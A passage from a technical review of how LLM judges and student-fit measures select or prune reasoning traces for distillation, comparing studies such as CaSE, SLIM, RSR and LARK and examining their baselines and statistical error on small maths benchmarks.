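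A developer might accept these losses if the remaining data were much cleaner. Suppose half of the 40-step traces are flawless, the other half contain one bad step each, and the judge catches half of the bad steps. The table shows the results for different numbers of tolerated flags per trace.

| Flags tolerated | Flawless traces kept | Traces with one bad step kept | Flawless share of kept traces |
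|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 23% | 66% |
| 1 | 81% | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 95% | 89% | 52% |

Dropping every sample with a flag raises the share of flawless traces from 50% to 66% but discards two-thirds of the data. Allowing one flag per sample keeps 72% of the data but barely improves it. In this example, deleting only the flagged steps keeps nearly all of the text and leaves a smaller share of bad steps. Bad steps make up 1.25% of the original data, 0.84% after dropping every flagged sample, and 0.64% after step deletion. These figures don't account for the damage that deletion does to the steps around each cut.

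Real judges make correlated mistakes. A judge biased against a certain style may wrongly flag it many times in the same traces. More flawless traces then survive than if the mistakes were independent, but those lost are mostly in that style.

### What a filter tends to remove

Hard problems usually need long traces, which are more likely to be lost under a rule that drops any trace with a flagged step. Suppose half the traces in a pool solve easy problems in 20 steps and half solve hard ones in 150 steps, all without a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of steps, 67% of the easy traces survive and 5% of the hard ones, so the filtered set is 93% easy problems. A developer can limit this skew by comparing traces only with others of similar length, for example by keeping the half with the fewest flags per step in each length band.

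Filters can also remove exploration. A judge that scores conciseness will mark down a trace that tries three approaches and abandons two, even if the abandoned attempts explain why the third works. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's traces branch repeatedly and are much more redundant than those of gpt-oss-120b, so a conciseness criterion would reject more traces when DeepSeek-R1 is the teacher.

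It is unclear whether that would help the student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers, using the same 5,000 maths problems. All five students scored higher with DeepSeek-R1's traces than with gpt-oss-120b's, by 6.6 to 12.9 percentage points. The branching may not be the reason, though, as the researchers suggest that the gpt-oss models' reasoning patterns were unfamiliar to the students.

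Filtering whole samples can also reduce variety, because a judge with consistent preferences will keep choosing similar traces. Keeping only the best trace for each problem discards correct solutions that use other methods. This may hurt the trained model, since distinct solutions to the same problem helped Yuan and colleagues' model.

### Why a good trace may teach a student little

A judge normally scores a trace without knowing which student will train on it, but the best traces for one student may not be the best for another. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1% on four maths benchmarks and Qwen3-8B scored 82.5%. Yet Qwen2.5-7B did better after training on Qwen3-8B's traces (52.0%) than on DeepSeek-R1's (47.3%). The larger Qwen3-14B did better with DeepSeek-R1's traces (77.1%) than with Qwen3-8B's (74.6%).

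Training on a trace changes the student little if it already gives nearly every token a high probability, because the loss is then close to zero, however good the reasoning is. If the student gives many of the tokens a very low probability, it has to learn an unfamiliar way of writing along with the mathematics. Useful traces probably fall between these extremes.

The simplest way to select for fit is to average the log probabilities the student gives to a trace's tokens and keep the traces with the highest averages. This favours traces the student can nearly write already. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) discovered that it also has a length bias, which they describe in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*. They had Qwen3-4B-Base score 20 solutions to each of 800 maths problems, five from each of four models, and the selected traces had much longer steps than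 the rejected ones.

The bias comes from the first token of each step. The reasoning could go in many directions at that point, so the student gives the teacher's choice a low probability. In one example, a 13-token step begins with "Wait", which has a log probability of −6.32, and the whole step averages −1.86. Another step begins with the same word at −6.68 but runs to 58 tokens, so its average is −0.41. If the first token has a log probability of $a$ and each of the others has $b$, a step of $n$ tokens averages

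$$b+\frac{a-b}{n}$$

With $a=-6$ and $b=-0.3$, the average is −0.87 for a 10-token step and about −0.40 for a 60-token step. The longer step scores higher even though the student predicts its later tokens no better.

Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. One leaves the first token of every step out of the average. The other uses linear regression to estimate how much the score depends on $Z$, the proportion of tokens that begin a step, and then removes that part:

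$$s_{\text{corrected}}=s-\gamma Z$$

Here $s$ is the average log probability and $\gamma$ is the fitted coefficient, which was −0.68 over all four source models. A trace therefore gains 0.068 if one token in ten begins a step, and 0.014 if one in fifty does.

The researchers then kept a quarter of the 16,000 solutions and trained four students on them. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 36.4% on four maths benchmarks with the best uncorrected measure and 46.3% with the regression correction. When trained on the traces with the lowest corrected scores, it still averaged 43.6%. All four students did better on every benchmark with these traces than with the uncorrected selection. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding the bias, which had concentrated the selection on one source model, rather than from choosing traces to which the student assigns high probability. The main comparison doesn't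 include a random selection of the same size, which might have done nearly as well.

This bias comes from selecting traces by the student's probabilities. Selecting by a judge's scores also favours long steps when every step must pass, because a trace with fewer steps gives the judge fewer chances to flag a correct step by mistake. With either method, a developer can check for the problem before training by comparing step lengths in the kept and rejected traces.

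### Two measures that look for a middle ground

Yang and colleagues propose the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, or RSR. A token's surprisal is its negative log probability, so it is high when the student doesn't expect the token. A token's rank is its position when the student's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least probable. For a trace whose $k$-th token has rank $r_k$ and surprisal $s_k$,

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

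A low ratio is better because it means that the student would probably not have written these tokens but ranked most of them near the top of its candidates. The cap of 100 stops a few bizarre tokens from dominating the sum.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, start instead from how fast a student learns from a trace. With very small training steps, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls in proportion to the squared size of its gradient, so its relative rate of decrease is

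$$\rho=\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\rVert^2}{\mathcal{L}}$$

Calculating a gradient for every candidate trace is expensive, so LARK estimates each trace's contribution to $\rho$ from the student's predictions alone. Let $\ell_k$ be the mean surprisal of trace $k$. Let $b_k$ be its mean squared error, which compares the student's probabilities at each position with a target of 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. After some rearranging, LARK ranks the traces for a problem by

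$$2b_k-c\,\ell_k,\qquad c=\frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}$$

where the sums run over all the candidates for that problem. A high score is better. The squared error for a token can't exceed 2, but surprisal has no upper limit. A trace therefore scores well if the student is often wrong about the next token but seldom finds the teacher's choice almost impossible.

An invented example shows that the two measures rank cases similarly. In each row, the student assigns a different probability to the teacher's token, and $c$ is 0.5.

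| Probability of teacher's token | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal (lower is better) | LARK score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 | −0.01 |
| 0.1, with 0.9 on one other token | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 2.09 |
| 0.001, with 0.9 on one other token | 80 | 6.91 | 11.6 | 0.16 |

Both prefer the middle row, where the student was confident about another token but had the teacher's choice in second place.

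LARK's shortcut is only a rough estimate. Yu and colleagues calculated the exact gradients for 50 problems with 33 traces each. The shortcut picked the same top trace as the exact calculation about 38% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pick.

### Judges, random choice and fit to the student

Yang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison. They had 33 traces for each of 5,000 problems, three from each teacher, and each selection method chose one trace per problem. The judge, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off, scored accuracy, rigour, completeness, efficiency and presentation, then gave an overall score between 0 and 1. They trained each student three times on each selected set. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks. Its last two rows show results for training on all 5,000 traces from one teacher, QwQ-32B, and on 55,000 traces with no selection.

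| Training traces | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 | 44.0 |
| Highest average log probability | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 45.1 |
| Keyword rule | 72.3 | 25.8 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 31.2 | 47.8 |
| Highest judge score | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 | 48.5 |
| Lowest RSR | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 | 51.3 |
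| QwQ-32B only | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 | 50.1 |
| One trace from every teacher (55,000) | 72.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 | 52.5 |

The judge beat random choice for all five students, by 4.6 points on average, and RSR beat the judge by another 2.8. But the keyword rule came within a point of the judge, even though it only favors long traces and frequent use of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", without assessing the argument. The judge, Qwen3-32B, is well behind the best current models, and a stronger one might have beaten the keyword rule by more.

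Much of the benefit may come from choosing the right teacher rather than the right trace. Training on QwQ-32B's traces alone beat the judge's selection for every student. RSR did slightly better than QwQ-32B alone, but it took between 45% and 77% of its traces from QwQ-32B. When Yang and colleagues removed QwQ-32B and three other teachers, RSR still beat the judge and random choice for the two students they tested. However, those students scored slightly lower with RSR (76.8% and 50.0%) than with their best remaining single teacher (77.2% and 52.0%).

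Choosing a teacher by RSR can avoid most of the work of training a student on each candidate. With 200 traces from each of six teachers, the teachers chosen this way produced students that averaged 48.3%, compared with 48.7% for the best possible choices.

Selection also hurts performance when the student needs more data. Llama-3.1-8B reached 41.5% when trained on all 55,000 traces, but 28.5% on the 5,000 that RSR selected. Qwen3-14B, however, did 5.9 points better with the selected set. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Llama model had previously been trained on less reasoning and needed more examples to learn it.

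Discarding wrong answers first didn't improve RSR's selection. The average was 50.7% when the researchers removed traces with wrong answers wherever a correct one was available, and 51.3% when they didn't.

Yu and colleagues reused the same pool of traces to test LARK, and their results look much worse for the judge. They gave the student five tries at each question and counted it as solved if any were correct. Each cell shows the average over three maths benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, followed by the average without GPQA.

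| Student | Random choice | Highest judge score | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4 / 45.6 | 48.7 / 48.1 | 58.0 / 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.0 / 14.5 | 22.7 / 16.4 | 26.3 / 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8 / 25.6 | 30.1 / 25.8 | 41.1 / 32.6 |

On the published averages, the judge does barely better than random choice for one student and worse for another. When the researchers selected three traces per problem instead of one, the judge did worse than random choice for all three students. But the averages include GPQA, whose questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the correct one 76% of the time. Every model in the study scored below that, which suggests that the GPQA results depend partly on how often a model gives a readable answer and how much its answers vary. On maths alone, the judge does better than random choice in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.5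 points, so in both studies a judge helps a little.

Without GPQA, LARK still leads the judge by 2.5 to 7.3 points with one trace per problem. RSR averaged 50.9%, 22.5% and 32.4% on the four benchmarks, well behind LARK for every student. This result calls for caution, though, because the ± figures that Yu and colleagues report cover only repeated tests of the same trained model, not variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues also describe every trace in the pool as having a correct answer, but Yang and colleagues, who built the pool, found that only about 82% did.

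The students in the LARK study were also much weaker. After training on randomly chosen traces from this pool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.7% of MATH500 problems in at least one of five tries, while the same model trained on random choices in Yang and colleagues' study averaged 82.8%. Yang and colleagues trained for twice as many passes through the data at twice the learning rate, and differences in grading may also have contributed. A measure that selects traces the student learns from quickly should help most when training is light, so LARK's lead might shrink with more training.

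The studies even disagree about which teachers suit Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues found that traces from the two gpt-oss models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had some of the highest LARK scores and produced some of the best students on AMC problems. Yang and colleagues found that the same three models were the worst teachers for that student, and selecting by RSR kept almost none of their traces. Both studies support matching traces to the student, but they don't settle how to measure the match.

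Measures of fit also use less compute than judges, at least for a single student. Scoring 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces took 12 GPU-hours with the judge and one with RSR, which needs only one pass through each trace and generates no text. However, the developer has to recalculate RSR for every new student, while a judge's scores can be reused. At these rates, the judge uses less compute once the developer trains more than 12 students.

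### Selecting from the opening of a trace

All of these methods need complete traces, most of which the developer then discards. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that the opening of a trace can be enough to select a sample. The method looks for problem difficulty and variety, which developers often use a language model to assess.

A reasoning model usually begins by restating the problem and picking out what matters, which takes about 100 tokens. The method adds random noise to the student's weights until its loss on these tokens has doubled or tripled. The loss rises sharply for hard problems but stays fairly low for easy ones. On a set of medical questions, this loss matched another model's difficulty ratings better than trace length did. The method splits the samples from each source into two groups by loss and discards the easier group.

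To select varied traces, the method measures the loss on each trace's first 1,000 tokens with several altered versions of the student. If two traces have similar losses across these versions, training on them should change the student in similar ways, so the method groups such traces and draws samples from every group. On medical and mathematical data, it beat other selection methods by up to 1.7% and was 91% more token-efficient.

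The June method still needs some complete traces, because it fine-tunes the student on them to create the altered versions. In November, the same group removed most of this requirement. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, fine-tune a small set of extra weights on a few complete traces. They then have the teacher write only the openings of the rest and complete only the traces they select.

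This can greatly reduce the number of tokens generated. Suppose a developer has 100,000 problems and a complete trace averages 10,000 tokens. Generating every trace takes a billion tokens. Generating only the first 100 tokens for every problem takes 10 million. If half of the problems are hard enough to keep, extending those openings to 1,000 tokens takes another 45 million, and completing 5,000 of them takes 45 million more. The total is 100 million tokens, a tenth of the billion needed to generate every trace, plus the few complete traces needed at the start.

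In the November experiments, a student trained on 5,000 selected maths samples did as well as one trained on OpenThoughts-Math, a heavily filtered set of 89,000. Preparing the data was 53 times faster. With 7,500 samples, accuracy was 2.5% higher than with OpenThoughts-Math.

*From Weeks to Hours* also recommends choosing the teacher whose openings have the lowest average loss under the untrained student. Results from Yang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Students averaged 45.6% when the teacher was chosen for lowest average surprisal, compared with 48.3% when it was chosen by RSR. However, Yang and colleagues measured complete traces, and openings may behave differently.

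The opening of a trace doesn't show mistakes the teacher makes later, so selecting by the opening replaces the search for hard and varied problems but not the check for bad reasoning. A developer could use both selection and a judge by choosing problems from the openings of their traces, completing those traces, and having the judge read only the completed ones. In the example above, the judge would read 5,000 traces instead of 100,000. If the judge rejected one, the teacher could write another trace for the same problem, so the training set wouldn't lose the hard problems that a strict filter tends to remove.

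## Step deletion and sample filtering compared with unfiltered data

In most of the comparisons so far, the questions, the number of samples or the amount of training changed along with the filter. Two studies come closer to a direct test. Do and colleagues tried both step deletion and sample filtering with their causal judging method, CaSE. Yao and colleagues designed SLIM so that they could switch deletion and sample selection on and off separately. The strength of each study's evidence depends on what it held fixed.

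### What a fair comparison needs

The filtered and unfiltered students should start from the same model, and their training data should come from the same source. They should also get the same amount of training, but this is hard to arrange because the filtered set is smaller. With the same number of epochs (passes through the data), the filtered student gets fewer weight updates, and with the same number of updates, it sees each sample more often.

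Repetition alone can change the result substantially. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, an open model, for 51,200 updates, with one sample per update. Average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME problems was 17% after one epoch on 51,200 samples, and 39% after 32 epochs on a random 1,600 of those samples. Part of the reason is that students trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers before running out of tokens, compared with almost 89% after 32 epochs. A judge that kept 3% of this data could therefore seem to double the student's accuracy even if the whole gain came from repetition.

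A comparison also needs an unfiltered baseline, to show whether filtering improves on keeping everything, and a random baseline of the same size as the filtered set, to show whether the judge's choices improve on random selection. Filtering can beat random selection without beating the full data, as it did when Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1K on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A student trained on s1K solved 15 problems, compared with 11 for one trained on 1,000 random samples from the same pool and 16 for one trained on the whole pool of 59,000. Training on s1K took seven GPU-hours, while training on the whole pool took 394.

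Many studies include only one of these baselines. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a judge kept the 2,322 of 2,999 web-browsing runs that it rated successful. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on these solved 41.5% of 381 test tasks, compared with 37.0% for a student trained on all the runs. This is encouraging, but the study had no random subset of 2,322 runs for comparison. If both students trained for the same number of updates, the filtered one also trained on each run about 29% more often.

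The benefit of filtering also depends on the size of the subset, so a study that tests only one size could find a large gain or almost none. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judge-filtered and random data at several sizes, using Llama-2-7B-Chat as the student. Filtering with DeepSeek-V3 generally beat random selection, but at some middle sizes the random subsets did about as well. The student's performance rose with the first, best samples, fell as weaker ones were added, and rose again once the set was large.

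Deletion needs its own control, in which the developer cuts the same amount of text at random, as Xiao and colleagues did for PIR. Each condition also needs several training runs, because the random seed alone can move a score by a point or more. The score should come from an answer key or a grader that wasn't used for filtering.

### CaSE's two experiments

Do and colleagues pruned steps from s1K-1.1 in one experiment and selected 1,000 of the 159,000 Gemini samples in the other. They trained student models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on MATH, GPQA and AIME 2024. They report that both filters beat random selection and the original curated sets, with particularly large gains from sample filtering.

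The experiments differ in much more than the unit of removal, so they can't support the conclusion that dropping whole samples works better than cutting steps.

Do and colleagues chose s1K-1.1 for the deletion experiment because it was more competitive than s1K. A filter has less room to improve a student that already performs better.

The sample filter could also choose any 1,000 of 159,000 samples, whereas step deletion had to keep the same 1,000 questions and could only shorten their traces. The sample filter therefore changed the questions, their difficulty, the mix of subjects and the length of the traces all at once. Any of these changes could help or hurt the student model, even if the judge could not tell good steps from bad ones.

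The baselines also differ. s1K-1.1 is the right unfiltered baseline for step deletion because it contains the same samples with nothing cut. The baseline for sample filtering, s1K, is already a selection of 1,000 samples. Beating it shows that one way of choosing 1,000 samples works better than another, but not that the chosen samples beat the whole pool. Do and colleagues report no student trained on the whole pool.

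It isn't clear which text the judge scored. Do and colleagues write that CaSE evaluates each step of "the solution (or attempt)". In s1K, an attempt is the written solution that follows the thinking. *s1K tokenized*, a public copy of the dataset, stores the two in separate fields. If the judge scored only the attempts, it didn't check the long thinking that makes up most of the student's training data.

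A fair comparison of step deletion and sample filtering would use one judge to score one pool of samples. One student model would train on a fixed number of samples with the rejected steps removed, and a second would train on the same number of samples in which every step passed. The first student's baseline would train on the uncut versions of its samples, and the second's on randomly chosen samples.

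### How many problems the gains represent

The last column assumes that the sample-filtering accuracies come from three runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Do and colleagues don't name the benchmark or the number of runs in their table, but every figure in it is a multiple of 1/90, which is what three runs on 30 problems would give. AIME 2024 is also one of the three benchmarks in the chart that the table accompanies.

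| Student | s1K (%) | Every step passed (%) | Correct attempts out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16.67 | 18.89 | 15 → 17 |
| 8B | 18.89 | 24.44 | 17 → 22 |
| 32B | 30.00 | 36.67 | 27 → 33 |

The largest gain, 6.67 points, is two more problems per run. The smallest is two more correct attempts in all three runs together.

The baseline is uncertain. Do and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student scored 30.0% after training on s1K, while Muennighoff and colleagues reported 50.0% with the same data and student size. This 20-point gap is three times the largest gain from filtering. It probably comes from differences in training and testing settings, such as how long each team let the model reason.

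The computer used for testing can also affect a model's score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran identical tests on five computer clusters, and one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. Comparisons within one study avoid most of this variation if the researchers test both student models with the same settings on the same equipment.

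### Sampling error on 30 problems

A benchmark score varies by chance for two reasons. A model gives different answers when it tries the same problem again, and the 30 problems are themselves a small sample of all the problems that could have been on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two. For $n$ problems with $K$ tries at each, the standard error of the score is

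$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_q+\frac{V_a}{K}\right)}$$

Here $V_q$ measures how much the model's chance of success varies between problems, and $V_a$ measures how much its results vary when it retries the same problem. With one try per problem, the two add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. At 30% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{30}}\approx 0.084$$

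or 8.4 percentage points.

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. The errors in the two scores partly cancel when both models face the same problems, because a hard set lowers both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one try per problem, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. On AIME, two students at this level would have to differ by more than 16 points, or about five problems, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

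Three runs reduce the error, but not enough. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) includes a useful measurement, in which one model tried each AIME 2024 problem 128 times. The researchers split the tries into 16 groups of eight, and the groups' average scores had a mean of 27.7% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points. An average of three runs would vary by

$$2.0\times\sqrt{8/3}\approx 3.3$$

points, and the difference between two such averages by about 4.6. If Do and colleagues' students were equally variable, their three gains were 0.5, 1.2 and 1.4 standard errors. None of them is convincing alone. All three students improved, however, and the average gain of 4.8 points is about 1.8 standard errors from zero. The filtered set is probably better than s1K on these problems, but a lucky result wouldn't be surprising.

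This estimate may be optimistic. Across nine models and 20 seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that single runs had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, compared with the 5.7 points implied by the 128 tries. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

More runs reduce only the error from variation in a model's answers, not the error from the choice of problems. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems. On 30 such problems, its score would have a standard error of 9.1 points with one run, 6.8 with three and 5.3 with an unlimited number. Results can also differ noticeably between one year's problems and another's. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) covers AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, and most of the models tested did substantially worse on those from 1994 and 2025.

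*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, treats the choice of questions as the main source of uncertainty, whereas Wang found that variation in a model's answers between runs is usually larger. Both can be right because reasoning models normally choose tokens with some randomness, which makes their answers change a lot. The model in the repeated *VANTAGE-Bench* tests always chose its most likely next token, so its answers barely changed.

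None of these calculations includes the variation between training seeds. Measuring it would require training each student several times, which Do and colleagues don't report doing.

### How SLIM scores and selects samples

Yao and colleagues used the same data pool for step deletion and sample filtering. After their judge, QwQ-32B, selects the parts of a trace to cut, each remaining part gets 0.2 points for each of the five criteria it meets. The trace's quality score $S$ is the length-weighted average of these scores. If a 3,000-token part meets all five criteria and a 1,000-token part meets three, the trace scores 0.9.

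Because the scoring comes after deletion, a teacher's trace with many bad steps can still get full marks if all of them were removed.

Simply keeping the highest scores would favour traces with few parts, and Yao and colleagues worried that a student trained on such traces would explore less. Their sampling rule first measures how underrepresented each kind of trace would be. If $F(i)$ is the share of traces with $i$ parts in the whole pool, and $F_{\text{top}}(i)$ is the share among the highest-scoring traces, the shortfall is

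$$\Delta_i=\frac{F(i)-F_{\text{top}}(i)}{F(i)}$$

A trace with $n$ parts then gets the combined score

$$\alpha S+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\Delta_n-\Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max}-\Delta_{\min}}$$

The fraction is 1 for the most underrepresented number of parts and 0 for the most overrepresented. Suppose a 12-part trace has a quality score of 0.85 and a fraction of 1, and a 3-part trace has a quality score of 0.95 and a fraction of 0. At $\alpha=0.8$, the longer trace scores 0.88 and the shorter one 0.76. The longer trace ranks higher whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.91.

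The rule tries every $\alpha$ from 0.60 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and assembles a candidate set for each. It keeps the set whose distribution of part counts is closest to the whole pool's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_i F(i)\log\frac{F(i)}{F_\alpha(i)}$$

where $F_\alpha(i)$ is the share of traces with $i$ parts in the candidate set.

The correction for the number of parts made little difference. Students trained on two-thirds of the edited data averaged 58.92% with the correction and 58.60% when Yao and colleagues selected traces by quality score alone. The weighting by length seemed to matter more. When every part counted equally regardless of length, the average fell to 56.74%, hardly better than the 56.41% from a random two-thirds of the edited traces. On a second dataset, equal weighting did slightly worse than random selection. Unless some of these differences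 are noise, a small change in the formula can apparently remove most of the benefit of selection.

### Deletion and selection on the same pool

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the original and the edited traces of the same samples, using both samples chosen by the quality score and equally large random subsets. The design therefore has an unfiltered baseline and a size-matched random one, but it lacks the random-deletion control.

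The researchers developed the method on the main pool, OpenSourceR1-Hard, which has 59,759 samples, and kept a second pool of 12,719 samples, DeepMath-Hard, as a fresh test. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2024 and MATH500.

| Pool | Samples kept | Chosen by | Original traces (%) | Edited traces (%) | Gain from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceR1-Hard | All | – | 58.06 | 59.60 | +1.54 |
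| OpenSourceR1-Hard | Two-thirds | Quality | 57.06 | 58.92 | +1.86 |
| OpenSourceR1-Hard | Two-thirds | Chance | 56.23 | 56.41 | +0.18 |
| OpenSourceR1-Hard | One-third | Quality | 54.48 | 54.49 | +0.01 |
| OpenSourceR1-Hard | One-third | Chance | 52.76 | 52.65 | −0.11 |
| DeepMath-Hard | All | – | 50.21 | 52.53 | +2.32 |
| DeepMath-Hard | Two-thirds | Quality | 48.25 | 49.12 | +0.87 |
| DeepMath-Hard | Two-thirds | Chance | 47.05 | 48.53 | +1.48 |

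Every student was trained for 24,000 updates with a batch size of five. If five is the total batch size, each processed 120,000 samples, which is about two epochs on all of OpenSourceR1-Hard, three on two-thirds of it and six on one-third. Within each row, both students trained for the same number of epochs, but the one with edited traces trained on less text.

Yao and colleagues also tested more carefully than Do and colleagues. They averaged scores over the last four checkpoints of each training run, testing each checkpoint three times on the small benchmarks and once on MATH500. Averaging keeps a single unusually good checkpoint from determining the result. But the four checkpoints come from the same run, so the average doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

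The eight comparisons help with that problem, because each used two newly trained students. The gains from deletion average 1.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Treating them as independent repeats gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.8 points. Deletion therefore probably raises this student's scores on these benchmarks by about a point. The interval doesn't account for the choice of test problems, which were the same in every comparison.

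Averaging over four benchmarks obscures large changes in both directions. On the full OpenSourceR1-Hard pool, deletion raised the AIME 2025 score from 29.18% to 35.03% but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 47.50% to 44.15%. On the random two-thirds, it lowered the AMC score from 68.23% to 60.40%, a drop of more than three of the 44 problems, while AIME 2025 again rose by 5.85 points. Most of these swings are probably chance, since there is no obvious reason that cutting bad reasoning would help on one year's AIME and hurt on another's. MATH500, with 500 problems, is much steadier. The eight gains on it average only 0.3 points, although students that already solve most of its problems have less room to improve.

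Students trained on selected traces also scored higher than those trained on random subsets of the same size, by 0.59 to 2.51 points across six comparisons, with an average gain of 1.4. But students trained on all the traces scored higher still. On OpenSourceR1-Hard, training on all the edited traces gave an average of 59.60%, compared with 58.92% for the selected two-thirds. On DeepMath-Hard, the figures were 52.53% and 49.12%. With the original traces, training on the full pools was also better, by 1.0 and 2.0 points. Selection didn't save any training compute, because every student trained for 24,000 updates.

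Yao and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. Two-thirds of the data, with both deletion and selection, gave 58.92%, compared with 58.06% for the whole unfiltered pool. The advantage comes from deletion, since selection without it gave 57.06%. It also does not carry over to DeepMath-Hard, where the filtered two-thirds gave 49.12% and the whole unfiltered pool gave 50.21%.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, smaller training sets did worse even though the student repeated each sample more often. With smaller random subsets of the original traces, the average fell from 58.06% to 56.23% and then to 52.76%. Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite when they kept the number of updates the same. Differences between the students may explain the conflict. Kopiczko and colleagues used general base models that often failed to finish an answer after one epoch, while Yao and colleagues used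 a maths model that trained for at least two epochs even on the full pool. Given these mixed results, a developer can't assume that repetition will make up for discarded samples.

### Whether the two operations help each other

On two-thirds of OpenSourceR1-Hard, step deletion and sample selection seem to work better together. Deletion added 1.86 points with selected samples and 0.18 with random ones. Selection added 2.51 points with edited traces and 0.83 with the originals.

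A plausible reason is that SLIM scores traces after deleting their bad steps, so the condition with selection but no deletion restores steps that were not scored. Some of its training traces may have scored well only because the judge had removed their worst steps. A fair test of selection alone would score the original traces.

The pattern reverses on DeepMath-Hard, where deletion added 0.87 points with the selected samples and 1.48 with the random ones, and selection added 0.59 points with edited traces and 1.20 with the originals. Chance could easily produce both patterns. If one gain typically varies by 0.9 points, the difference between two gains varies by about 1.3, and the observed differences are −0.61 on DeepMath-Hard and 1.68 in the other pool.

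Chance also seems a better explanation for why deletion added nothing on one-third of OpenSourceR1-Hard. Yao and colleagues suggest that a 7-billion-parameter student depends heavily on the amount of training data, so the loss of text cancels the benefit of removing bad parts. However, that third contains about 20,000 samples, and deletion produced its largest gain, 2.32 points, on the whole of DeepMath-Hard, which is smaller.

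In SLIM's results, deleting steps while keeping every sample gave the best average in both pools, so they give no reason to prefer sample filtering to deletion when the developer can train on the whole pool. If the developer can use only two-thirds of the samples, selecting them by quality works better than selecting them at random, whether or not steps are also deleted.

Yao and colleagues also selected a set of 1,000 edited samples, the same size as s1K-1.1. Their student averaged 37.49% when trained on this set and 35.85% when trained on s1K-1.1, but its MATH500 score was two points lower with the edited set. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because they had removed every problem that either of two smaller models could solve and didn't train a student on 1,000 random samples from what was left.

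### Shorter traces and fewer changes of approach

The length measurements compare the selected, edited two-thirds with a random two-thirds of the original traces, so they show the combined effect of step deletion and sample filtering. "Parts" are again the sections that begin with phrases such as "Alternatively".

| Average per trace | OpenSourceR1-Hard | DeepMath-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in training traces | 8,586 → 7,247 | 8,652 → 7,438 |
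| Tokens in student's outputs | 5,306 → 5,189 | 6,994 → 6,363 |
| Parts in training traces | 12.45 → 8.72 | 12.18 → 7.35 |
| Parts in student's outputs | 8.51 → 6.66 | 10.74 → 8.44 |

Filtering shortened the student's outputs much less than it shortened the training traces. On OpenSourceR1-Hard, the traces lost 15.6% of their tokens and the outputs lost only 2.2%. PIR had the opposite effect, perhaps because it cuts individual checks and corrections while SLIM cuts whole attempts.

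The number of parts fell much more than the number of tokens. The student switched approach less often and wrote longer parts, which averaged 1,131 tokens, up from 1,005. Yao and colleagues interpret this as deeper reasoning. Some models are known to abandon each idea after a few lines, and SLIM's criteria directly penalise this, so the interpretation is reasonable. But the number of parts counted also depends on particular phrases. A student that sees "Alternatively" less often in training may write it less often, even if it changes approach just as much.

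### Grading with the filtering judge

Both studies report that filtering improved the reasoning in the students' outputs as well as the accuracy of their answers. They assessed that reasoning by the same criteria they had used to choose the training data.

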